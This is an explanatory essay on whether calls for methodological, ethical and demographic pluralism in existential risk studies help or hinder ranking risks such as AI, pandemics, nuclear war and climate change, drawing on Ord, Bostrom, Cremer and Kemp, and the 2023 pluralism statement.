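# Does pluralism help or hinder the ranking of existential risks?

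## What ranking existential risks means, and what pluralism asks for

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and natural hazards such as asteroid impacts. A small academic field, existential risk studies, has developed since the early 2000s to study them. Much of its work is comparing the risks, so that people with limited money and time know where to start.

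Since about 2020, some researchers in and around the field have objected that these comparisons rest on too few methods, too few ethical outlooks and too narrow a set of people, and have called for pluralism. Other researchers answer that some risks are far larger than others, and that a community unwilling to say so would give up the most useful thing it can do. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things.

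### What counts as existential

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), a sharp critique of their own field, Cremer and Kemp compare three definitions of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could cause Earth-originating intelligent life to die out early, or to drastically and permanently lose its "potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had earlier proposed a more abstract definition, an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average worth of all the ways the future might go, each weighted by its probability.

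Extinction is an existential catastrophe under all of these definitions, but they differ on which futures count when people survive. Bostrom ties potential to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under his definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put that future in the same class as nuclear extinction. Ord leaves humanity to decide what its potential is during a later period of collective thought that he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential until someone has said what it is.

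The expected-value version covers a different case. Suppose a totalitarian state takes over the world, oppresses everyone for a time and then collapses. Bostrom's definition does not fit, because humanity's potential has survived. But when the regime took power, there was a good chance it would last forever, so the expected value of the future fell sharply.

So the choice of definition determines which risks are ranked and how large they look. It also affects how people read the estimates. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of total existential risk as the chance of extinction, though it also covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia.

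A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not recovery follows. Definitions of this term also vary, and Beard and Torres (2024) collect several in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, from "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale" to the death of about a tenth of the world's population (some 800 million people today) or comparable damage. Every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk, but not every global catastrophic risk is existential. A plague that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one on Bostrom's or Ord's definition. Cremer and Kemp think the boundary is hazy because nobody understands societies well enough to know which disasters they recover from.

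### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Ranking risks by scale means ordering them by expected loss, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. If two catastrophes would be equally bad but one is a hundred times as likely, its expected loss is a hundred times as large.

Scale alone does not tell anyone where to put the next dollar. For that the field took over a method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. Beard and Torres trace the method to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. It consists of three questions. How important is the problem (the same thing as scale)? How neglected is it, meaning how little money and effort already go to it? And how tractable is it, meaning how much of it would extra effort solve? The three fit together as factors of a single quantity:

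good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars doubles a budget of one million but barely changes a budget of a billion.

Ranking risks by how much a given sum would reduce them can reverse their order by size. Suppose risk A has a probability of 1 in 10 and risk B a probability of 1 in 1,000, with equal losses if either occurs. If ten million dollars would remove a thousandth of risk A, spending it there lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If the same sum would remove a fifth of risk B, it lowers the chance by 2 in 10,000. The money then achieves twice as much when spent on B, even though A is a hundred times more likely.

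Many effective altruists put AI safety first, and Beard and Torres explain that they can do so without necessarily believing AI is the most likely cause of catastrophe. These effective altruists judged AI safety to be both tractable and neglected, especially compared with nuclear security and climate change, which already had more people working on them. Neglect is also the factor that changes fastest, since it shrinks as funding arrives.

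### Ord's estimates of 2020

Most of the dispute refers to Ord's ranking. In *The Precipice*, he gave his personal probabilities that various causes would bring about an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The table shows his main figures and the changes he saw by February 2024.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Direction, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 | mixed |
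| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | mixed (pandemics generally) |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | about 1 in 30 | not discussed |
| Other human-made risks | about 1 in 50 | not discussed |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 | not discussed |
| All causes together | about 1 in 6 | no new figure |

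The total of one in six is consistent with the seven rows, which combine to about 18% if treated as independent. The two catch-all rows account for a good share of that. AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change alone would give about 13%.

Ord asked readers to take his figures as showing the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Dividing the AI figure by three and multiplying the nuclear figure by three still leaves AI about eleven times larger. Doing the same with AI and engineered pandemics reverses their order. With margins that wide, Ord's estimates give only a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of risks and leaves others unranked. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found a factor of three surprisingly narrow for such a subject. How far anyone can trust probabilities of this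 kind is a separate dispute.

The rows also depend on how one groups the risks. MichaelA, a researcher writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed five ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, including a system that pursues its own goals and one that faithfully serves a malicious owner. He could not tell which of them the 1 in 10 estimate covers. "Other human-made risks" combines dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If these five share a 1 in 50 risk, at least one must have a probability of about 1 in 250 or more, four times the figure for nuclear war, though few people in the field spend much time on any of them. As MichaelA points out, all the figures mainly concern scale, so they are not enough by themselves to decide where to work or give.

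In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of 4 February 2024, Ord returned to these now-dated numbers and went through the four best-known risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading well below the worst scenario and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less probable. He judged that nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. On pandemics, he weighed the poor performance of health institutions during Covid against the arrival of vaccines within a year. On AI, he considered the race between large technology companies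 bad and the new interest from governments good, and he thought the shift to language models had both good and bad effects.

He gave no new probabilities. The old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed by that much. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put existential risk this century at roughly one in six.

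### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. Both have worked in the field and sympathize most with the newest wave, but they say that the waves are neither rival schools nor stages that replaced each other, and that many scholars have moved between them.

They date the field's beginning as a unified subject to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Earlier scientists had mostly warned about one danger at a time, usually nuclear weapons or environmental collapse. Bostrom treated the dangers as a single class, defined by the damage they would do to the long-term future, and derived the rule that altruists should maximize the probability of avoiding existential disaster. He and others in this first wave sorted risks by their primary cause (asteroid, engineered virus, superintelligent machine) and looked for ways to stop each cause from leading to catastrophe.

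The second wave came with effective altruism after 2009. It brought far more money and people, the three-question method described above, and the habit of assigning a subjective probability to any event, however little evidence there is. It also brought longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future deserves very great weight because most people who will ever live may live then.

Researchers in the third wave, many of them from earth science, disaster studies and public policy, dislike sorting risks by a single cause. They argue that a hazard such as a volcanic eruption becomes a catastrophe only through a society's exposure and vulnerabilities, such as a food supply concentrated in a few regions. Many also don't treat maximizing future value as the goal. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher in this group, complained that the field prefers "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly,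 fit a known discipline and flatter human ingenuity, over slow-building "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion or freshwater scarcity.

Pluralism still allows risks to be ranked. Beard and Torres describe a third-wave proposal to judge a risk's importance by how widely and for how long it would do harm, how soon it will arrive, and whether civilization can avoid confronting it. These criteria change the order of the risks, placing climate change high and self-replicating nanobots low.

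Cremer and Kemp call the founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it rests on three pillars. Transhumanism holds that there is value in moving beyond present human biology, through radical enhancement or digital minds. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone who could come to exist. Strong longtermism, in their account, adds that in some situations we may have to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Together, these views imply that failing to reach a vast, technologically mature civilization is the worst thing that could happen.

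Many people whom critics give this label reject it. One can worry about extinction, or rank AI first, without accepting all three pillars, and Beard and Torres note that effective altruism has no built-in commitment to transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp partly agree. They call the approach an "ideal type" whose texts and thinkers differ in specifics, and they admit that not every publication that draws on it supports every element. The label fits Bostrom's early papers well, but it does not fit everyone who ranks risks by scale.

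### The pluralist statements

The calls for pluralism came in several documents over a little more than two years:

- December 2021: Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Democratising Risk*. They asked the field to diversify and to put its policy recommendations before ordinary citizens.
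- 11–14 May 2023: the two institutes held a joint workshop on "pluralisms" in existential risk studies.
- August 2023: eighteen researchers, most of them academics, released a text that came out of the workshop, Futerman and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). The signatories included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and SJ Beard of CSER.
- 11 March 2024: CSER (2024) published a set of principles for the field with 27 names in support. Kemp and Beard signed, and so did Ord and Jaan Tallinn, the technology investor who co-founded the centre.

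The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organization that the risk scholar Seth Baum founded in 2011, issued its own statement. *Greening the universe*, a paper by GCRI research associate Andrea Owe, prompted the statement.

Calls for "pluralism" in these documents mean several different things. Methodological pluralism is the view that a field should use several methods and kinds of evidence because none is good enough alone. Futerman and colleagues say they disagree among themselves about how much probability forecasts matter and whether we can learn anything about terminal disasters from smaller ones. They want to hear more from political scientists, archaeologists, anthropologists and sociologists.

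Value pluralism here means the view that the field should work from several ethical outlooks rather than one. Owe's paper illustrates this. She shares the utilitarians' wish to do as much good as possible at any distance in space and time, but for her that good is ecological flourishing, so her long-term goal is living ecosystems across the cosmos. She also puts avoiding catastrophe first, as a means to that end. Baum and his colleagues at GCRI add that agreement on this priority is not guaranteed. Some ethical views give global catastrophe little weight, and a few even favor making it more likely. GCRI's leaders reject those few but still find them worth studying.

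Pluralism can also mean a wider range of people and funders. Cremer and Kemp describe a field concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, where analytic moral philosophers dominate the highest levels. By their count on 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of it on existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Futerman and colleagues want more researchers from outside the United States and northern Europe, and they want the power to support different approaches to be spread across the community rather than left to "a few actors and funders".

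Calls for pluralism can be vague about what should vary. A research center could hire from every continent and still train all its staff in the same expected-value method, and a single foundation could pay for work from five ethical outlooks. An early commenter on the forum copy of the 2023 statement complained about this vagueness and asked the signatories to say which approaches deserve another look and which should stay marginal. The complaint is fair, because the signatories list neglected disciplines but give no rule for what to leave out.

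### Inquiry and priorities

A further distinction, which applies to all of these, is between pluralism about inquiry and pluralism about priorities. Pluralism about inquiry means supporting many lines of research at once, which leaves open how anyone ranks the risks. Pluralism about priorities means spreading money and policy effort over several risks or outlooks instead of following one ranking. A foundation could pay ten teams with ten methods to study the risks, then put nearly all its money into whichever risk ranked highest. Another could trust a single method and still spread its money widely, because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth.

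Much of the argument goes wrong here, partly because pluralist texts mix claims about research with claims about what to do. Futerman and colleagues reason from sparse evidence to the need for "a variety of lines of inquiry", then suggest that converging on a single course of action may also be unwise. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Futerman and colleagues concede that pluralism would make the field slower to agree, "including around prioritisation", but think it is worth the delay. Cremer and Kemp, though hostile to the field's existing rankings, at one point call for a better way to rank risks, writing that if collective resources are to go to the highest-priority risk, the field needs a "more evidence-based, replicable prioritisation procedure".

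Ord also signed the Cambridge principles, about five weeks after the talk in which he said that none of his probabilities had moved far. He could do so without giving up his estimates, because the principles, which CSER published, do not rank AI above or below nuclear war. They call for openness about evidence, contrasting views and a say for everyone in how society responds. They also warn that concern for longer-term threats must not mean neglecting immediate social problems. That warning is relevant to budgets, but it doesn't determine how much money each problem should get or which should come first.

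Inquiry and setting priorities are distinct, but they overlap because some of the money pays for research. A scientist hired to study soil erosion is not studying engineered viruses. Futerman and colleagues grant that the community they want will take time, money and energy "that could be used for other purposes".

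## The case for pluralism

Futerman and colleagues give four reasons for building a pluralistic field despite its drawbacks. They start from their own disagreements, including over strong longtermism and how far to trust a few decision-makers who keep adjusting their own probabilities. They claim that each of them, by their own standards, would do better in a community that includes the others. This claim is demanding because it requires a researcher who is sure that AI is the largest risk to gain something, by their own standards, from colleagues who do archaeology or peace studies.

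### Hedging when evidence is sparse

Much of the reasoning about existential risk relies on new ideas and untested models, with little evidence for their assumptions. Futerman and colleagues accept that people can make evidence-based claims about the subject, but they think there is still too little evidence to decisively favor any single approach, so several sets of assumptions may be equally reasonable starting points. They would therefore hedge by pursuing several lines of research at once. They add that nobody yet knows which questions to ask, and that scientific communities are more creative when they are varied.

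Here they draw on the philosopher of science Adrian Currie, whose *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019) explains why these risks are so hard to study. Scientists can work out how often asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions happen from the traces they leave in rock, but there is no such record for catastrophes caused by new technology. The systems involved are also hard to isolate. An extreme solar flare would knock out satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer, and how far the damage spread would then depend on the links between trade, transport, health and politics. Finally, researchers don't know which dangers are missing from their list.

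Currie distinguishes cold searches, in which scientists work methodically through ideas close to those they already hold, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He argues that the incentives in science reward cold searches, while existential risk calls for hot ones. He bases his approach partly on palaeontology, where researchers with few remains to study do well by using whatever methods and evidence they can find.

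Hedging between approaches when evidence is thin also requires the assumption that extra work on an approach has diminishing returns. Approaches can all lack a decisive case and still differ in how promising they are. Suppose approach A has a 60% chance of being on the right track and approach B has a 10% chance. If every research team adds the same amount of progress, all of them should work on A. But suppose the first team on an approach makes half of the available progress, the second makes half of what remains, and so on. The expected progress from each successive team on A is then 0.30, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0375. The first team on B would add 0.05, so the fourth team should go to B. An approach with a 1% chance should get its first team only after six teams are working on A.

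Returns to research on a single method probably do fall roughly this way. The argument is therefore good for a field where most people use the same method, but it doesn't justify admitting every approach.

Pluralism can also help funders learn which research methods work. A funder who spreads money across several methods can see which ones produce results and move the money later. Spreading protective spending across several risks would teach a foundation much less, because a foundation that pays for protection against engineered pandemics, for example, may never find out whether it chose the right risk. Spreading protective spending therefore needs a separate justification, such as diminishing returns to spending on each risk.

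Futerman, speaking for himself in the discussion under the forum copy of the statement, suggested putting the hedge into practice by holding a funding lottery among all research proposals that clear a certain bar. This would still rank proposals, but only as above or below the bar.

### Disagreement as a source of ideas

Futerman and colleagues also think that people who keep talking despite disagreeing make discoveries none of them would have made alone. They expect these discussions to expose researchers to unfamiliar concepts and prevent "premature convergence", where a field settles on an answer before looking properly at the alternatives. They don't expect the discussions to end in agreement on one truth.

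Currie describes a case of this from palaeontology. For over a century, researchers divided the dinosaurs into a bird-hipped group and a lizard-hipped group, and placed early fossils in one or the other. In 2017 Baron and colleagues reanalysed a wide set of anatomical characters and drew the basic division in a different place. Critics then recovered the traditional tree, though by Baron's account with very weak support. Currie argues that the old tree had kept researchers from considering many hypotheses that they could now pursue. He doesn't claim that the new tree is correct.

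As an example from existential risk, Futerman bet that if one community had actively discussed both AI and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), it would have explored pausing or stopping the development of human-level AI much earlier. Cremer and Kemp had pointed to the same gap in 2021. In *The Precipice*, they write, Ord acknowledges that slowing AI development could lower the risk, yet he recommends research on making advanced AI safe, rather than delaying development, halting it or putting it under democratic control. They add that researchers on biological risk are often much more willing to stop dangerous work.

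Nobody can rerun the field's history to test Futerman's bet. But if he is right, pluralism about inquiry can change the ranking, because how tractable a risk is depends partly on which remedies people have thought of. A risk that seemed intractable moves up the list when someone finds a way to reduce it with few resources.

The benefits of disagreement give weaker support to the signatories' warning against converging on a single course of action. Researchers can keep arguing while funders act on the best current guess, as long as the funders keep listening. The argument counts against concentrating resources mainly when that would be hard to reverse, for example if funding work on only one risk caused expertise on the others to disappear.

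### Coalitions without a shared theory

Reducing existential risk often takes political power, and broad coalitions tend to have more of it. Futerman and colleagues expect many risks to have similar political causes, so they expect people who worry about different dangers to find reasons to cooperate. They hope a pluralistic community can produce "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed this idea from constitutional law in *Bridging the Gap*, suggesting that people concerned with AI's near-term problems and people concerned with its long-term effects could work together on policy without giving up their own goals.

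According to a summary of the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), these agreements are most useful when the theoretical disagreement looks intractable on the available information and the parties urgently need to deal with practical issues they share.

Disagreements about existential risk often meet the first condition, but ranking makes the second harder to meet. Someone who fears AI and someone who fears nuclear war might both support better crisis communication between rival governments without deciding which danger is greater. But if a foundation has ten million dollars and must choose between AI safety research and arms control, the same two people are competing for the money. An incompletely theorized agreement lets people act without a ranking when they can all support the same measure, but it doesn't help when they have to choose between measures.

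Shared causes matter more for ranking than Futerman and colleagues make clear. If rivalry between great powers makes nuclear war, engineered pathogens and reckless AI development more likely, easing that rivalry would lower three of Ord's estimates at once, but a list sorted by hazard would not include the rivalry itself. In the forum discussion, Futerman named research programs to look for such opportunities. One would map how risks cascade into each other and find the best places to intervene. Another would identify the organizations that produce the most risk and study how to reduce their power to do so. Both would still involve ranking, but of points of intervention instead of hazards.

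The coalition argument supports having many outlooks in the community. It also gives some support to spreading policy effort, since partners may leave a coalition that never addresses their concerns. But people can also unite behind one priority for different reasons, as Stix and Maas hoped they would on AI policy. Futerman and colleagues themselves say collaboration will work only when political aims coincide.

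### Several ethical outlooks

The signatories all have some doubt about which ethical view is best. Ethical theorists may be "climbing the same mountain", or they may be irreconcilably divided, and many signatories think nobody can settle which. Philosophers have reached no consensus either. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Any response to existential risk depends on beliefs about good and bad, so Futerman and colleagues want several ethical outlooks "heard and empowered". Many of them also see this as a matter of justice.

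Ethical uncertainty supports both kinds of pluralism, and it bears more directly on priorities than the other arguments do. If two credible ethical views rank the risks differently, following one ranking means ignoring the other view. But someone could take ethical uncertainty seriously and still concentrate on one risk. One way to handle the uncertainty is to weight each theory by how credible it seems and combine the results. Cremer and Kemp observe that total utilitarianism then tends to outweigh the other views once people assume large future populations, because the stakes are so much higher under that theory. To justify dividing the budget, pluralists need a rule that gives each view a share, and Futerman and colleagues don't propose one.

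People with different ethical views can also reach the same recommendation. GCRI gives the example of Andrea Owe, whose ecocentrism leads her to much the same near-term aim as that of a utilitarian who wants to protect future welfare.

Two of Owe's premises are that all places and times matter equally and that we should do as much good as possible. GCRI's leaders acknowledge that both are common in the field, including in their own largely utilitarian work. Only her third premise, ecocentrism, is unusual, and they know of just one earlier study of global catastrophic risk that embraced it. This overlap makes the example weaker evidence that very different outlooks converge, because Owe keeps both premises that make the far future so important and changes only what should fill it. An ecocentrist who cared only about ecosystems on Earth might reach the opposite conclusion about human survival,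 given how many species humans have driven extinct.

A shared near-term goal also doesn't settle how to rank the risks. Owe would see the collapse of wild ecosystems as a grave loss in itself, even if people went on living well, while a utilitarian who counted only human welfare would think it mattered much less. When GCRI's leaders write with Owe, they take no position between ecocentrism and utilitarianism and concentrate on points of agreement, including the importance of reducing catastrophic risk. They also look for measures that would suit people with no special interest in global catastrophe. Both practices make cooperation easier, but they don't determine how the risks compare.

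### Values inside the definitions

Cremer and Kemp think ethics enters the ranking even earlier, through the definition of existential risk. Whether an event threatens humanity's potential depends on which futures are worth having, and people disagree about that.

Cremer and Kemp's main example is the collapse of civilization. Ord counts unrecovered collapse, meaning a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe. They complain that he doesn't explain why agriculture would make humanity more likely to fulfil its potential. To someone who mainly values virtue, freedom or equality, a long future without industry may not be a catastrophe. People's values also affect how they see technological progress. A transhumanist may regard slowing it as a risk, while others see a risk in speeding it up.

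According to his critics, Ord counts the whole set of futures open to humanity as its potential. Humanity would choose among them in the Long Reflection, but only after reducing existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security. This approach has considerable merit, because people don't have to agree on the best future to see that an asteroid strike could rule out most of the good ones. Cremer and Kemp concede this point and also accept that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter.

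Cremer and Kemp reply that the choice between futures can't wait once the discussion moves beyond extinction. Ord's definition of existential risk covers permanent dystopias, and calling a society a dystopia already assumes a view about what makes a society good. Making the world safer also involves choices between values. They point to Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers extreme surveillance and policing as protection against devastating technologies. Some people would accept the danger that an authoritarian state might take over such a system, while others would find it appalling. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are when Ord writes that "we" should steer humanity to safety. They then argue for giving citizens a say, which is a separate claim about who should decide.

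They also prefer Bostrom's definition to Ord's in one respect. Bostrom states that the desirable future is technologically mature, so a reader who disagrees can see what to reject. Ord's term "potential" is so open that a researcher may bring in the same assumption without noticing. None of the usual definitions specifies how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last, before a risk counts as existential.

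These objections are strong for collapse, stagnation and dystopia, but much weaker for extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, condemns extinction because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and gives no weight to the people who would never be born. She and Ord can agree that extinction is bad while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

It is hard to say how much this changes Ord's ranking, because each of his estimates combines extinction with collapse and dystopia. His estimate of 1 in 10 for AI would barely change under different values if most of it is extinction, but if most of it is dystopia, it depends heavily on which societies one would call dystopian.

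Definitions also affect how much attention goes to catastrophes that fall short of existential. On Bostrom's early account, spending limited resources on a disaster that leaves technological maturity within reach would be a waste. Ord would spend something on large catastrophes because they can raise existential risk indirectly, but he puts direct risks first. Cremer and Kemp think this favors dangers such as AI, for which people can imagine a complete route to extinction, over climate change, where far more data limit speculation.

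### Four separate inquiries

To keep judgments about value out of the study of risk as far as possible, Cremer and Kemp would divide the field's work into four subjects:

- **Extinction ethics:** whether, and for what reasons, human extinction would be good or bad.
- **Existential ethics:** how good or bad different forms of society are, both today and in the far future.
- **Catastrophic risks:** what contributes to global catastrophes, and how probable they are.
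- **Extinction risks:** what makes human extinction more probable, including global catastrophes.

Cremer and Kemp think scientists can study catastrophic and extinction risks without waiting for philosophers to resolve the ethics, though they accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. They would leave the definition of existential risk to existential ethics. In a footnote to the 2021 version, they suggested that an easier first step would be to specify dystopias that most ethical theories reject, before developing a shared idea of human potential. By 2024 they had moved this suggestion into the main text. It is close to Ord's own strategy of dealing first with what nearly everyone wants to avoid.

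The separation would make it easier to rank extinction risks. They all have the same outcome, so ranking them by scale means ranking them by probability. Cremer and Kemp also suggest asking how much a given process or event raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world and its vulnerabilities, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. This would put AI and climate change on one scale, with indirect effects included. The contributions would overlap, because a nuclear war that grew out of a climate-related conflict would count under both nuclear war and climate change. But an analyst who could estimate the contributions could still rank them.

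Comparing an extinction risk with a smaller catastrophe is harder. In an invented example, one hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and another has a 1 in 50 chance of killing 1 billion, after which the survivors recover. The first causes 8 million expected deaths and the second causes 20 million, so on deaths alone the second is worse. The order reverses if extinction is more than two and a half times as bad as the deaths it involves, perhaps because future generations would never live. Whether extinction is that much worse is a question for extinction ethics, and risk analysis can't answer it. Separating the two subjects helps by showing where the value judgment comes in, but a funder with one budget still has to make that judgment.

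More recent work suggests that risks can be only partly ranked by existential potential. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) reviewed the field for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They found that no definition of either term had won universal acceptance, though a "common-sense understanding" of scale and scope had emerged. They also describe a 2025 study by ÓhÉigeartaigh, who judged the existential potential of volcanoes, space weather and asteroids to be low. He was more uncertain about climate change, biological agents, nuclear war, AI and unknown future technologies, and thought they warranted work on prevention. This ranking puts the dangers linked to human activity ahead of the natural ones, but it doesn't order AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, where most of the disagreement lies.

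### False alarms

CSER's Cambridge principles of 2024 add an argument from past mistakes. They recall that eminent academics once helped to mobilize social movements around the mistaken view that hundreds of millions of people were doomed to die in global famines, and that other academics insisted humanity risked "degeneration". The campaigns that followed did tremendous harm to people whom the campaigns' supporters considered unfit to make their own choices about having children, and gave many others good reason to distrust scientific experts. The principles also argue that reacting to a danger that doesn't threaten humanity can leave people less able to act on one that does.

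Because of this history, they ask for openness, above all when researchers speak with the authority of science. They want everyone to have a say in how to respond to a threat, but consider scientific methods and peer review essential for measuring it. Cremer and Kemp draw a similar division between risk analysis and ethics. They also think that people harmed by past campaigns have special expertise, as do those most likely to suffer from new threats such as runaway climate change and autonomous weapons.

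Past false alarms are a good reason to let critics examine a confident ranking before a lot of money or power depends on it. They do not justify preferring a longer list of dangers, because a field that admits more hazards on thin evidence will probably raise more false alarms. The CSER signatories do ask their colleagues to be "thoughtful and discriminating" about future dangers.

The signatories also believe that combating injustice now makes everyone more resilient, so some spending on present social problems would also reduce catastrophic risk. They don't say by how much, and without an estimate nobody can compare that spending with work on pandemics or AI.

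### The price of slower agreement

Futerman and colleagues expect pluralism to bring slower convergence on priorities, more conflict than at present and less unity. The most influential people would have to give up some of their influence, and today's dominant views would lose their dominance. The signatories accept these drawbacks for the sake of the community's "epistemic and ethical health". Their earlier arguments suggest that when the evidence is sparse and the ethics disputed, quick agreement may only mean that people have settled on the wrong answer sooner.

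In the forum discussion, Futerman said pluralism would produce more novel ideas but less depth along the current "orthodox" research paths. Currie similarly concedes that creative science may be less efficient than conservative science. Futerman also admitted that the statement was vague, and said it had to be to unite so many different people. This vagueness is a small example of pluralism's drawbacks, since the signatories could agree on the need for pluralism more easily than on what it should include.

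Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the present ranking is to be wrong and how much harm a delay would do. Futerman and colleagues estimate neither. Someone who thinks the ranking is roughly right and the largest danger is close will expect delay to do great harm.

Pluralists feel this pressure too. Maas and Beard, two of the 2023 signatories, had written *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) with Sundaram. Its first question was how scholars can choose which risks to prioritize. They gave no definitive answer, though they warned that many risks were growing more urgent. That urgency makes delay more harmful, but further inquiry is also more valuable while the question remains open.

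Funders can avoid some of the drawbacks of pluralism by acting before the field agrees. A foundation can act on a provisional ranking while paying other researchers to look for mistakes in it. The foundation would still have to pay those critics, and governments would still hear conflicting advice about which risk to tackle first.

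## The case for concentrating on the largest risks

A foundation that accepts everything the pluralists say about research still has to divide a budget. The case for concentrating that budget on the largest risks starts from how much risks differ in size. If one danger is a hundred times larger than another, splitting the money equally between them gives up much of the good it could do.

### Bostrom's argument

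The best-known version of the argument is in Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which estimates how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Including space settlement and digital minds makes Bostrom's totals far larger, but the argument doesn't depend on either.

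The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse, because only the second war would end a human history that may have barely begun.

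Bostrom concluded from this that we should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule he calls maxipok. He presents it as a rule of thumb "at best", for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral ends. He thinks the rule is useful for setting priorities because altruism is too scarce to use on many "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". He argues that if one way of helping does many orders of magnitude more good than the others, people who want to help should concentrate on it.

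Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, we judge each action by how much it changes the odds of avoiding existential catastrophe. This differs from planning for the worst case. Since nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, worst-case planning would have us assume that extinction is coming whatever we do, and Bostrom jokes that we should then all start partying. Because maxipok compares actions, the rule doesn't specify which risk to work on, and someone who follows it still has to compare asteroid defense with AI safety.

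Bostrom also worried that new research money would go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar tools, rather than to the largest risks, such as machine superintelligence, synthetic biology and totalitarianism, which don't suit those tools. He thought researchers might also drift towards global catastrophes that carry little existential risk. To show how neglected the subject was, he charted the number of academic papers on human extinction beside the numbers on dung beetles and *Star Trek*.

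This worry seriously challenges the pluralists' wish to bring in more disciplines. Archaeologists have evidence about how past societies collapsed but none about superintelligent machines, so bringing more of them into the field will probably produce more work on collapse. That work could be excellent and still leave the largest risk as poorly understood as before.

Yet the same paper suggests that the most cost-effective step at the time might be to fund analysis of "a wide range of existential risks" and possible remedies. This is consistent with concentrating on the largest risks, because nobody can do that without first looking for them. But Bostrom says much less about drawing on a wide range of methods or ethical outlooks than about studying a wide range of hazards.

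### What concentration achieves with Ord's figures

Ord's estimates can be used to quantify the argument. Suppose one unit of effort removes 1% of whichever risk it goes to. Spending that unit on AI, which Ord puts at 10%, lowers the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, while spending it on nuclear war, which he puts at 0.1%, lowers the total by 0.001 points. Dividing it equally among AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change lowers the total by about 0.034 points, a third of the reduction from spending it all on AI.

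None of the pluralists proposes an equal split, but using it as a benchmark shows how much a funder could lose by treating every well-known risk as equally deserving.

The calculation ignores diminishing returns. A common model of them is a logarithmic curve, where each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same further fraction of that risk. An extra dollar then reduces the risk by an amount proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already going to it.

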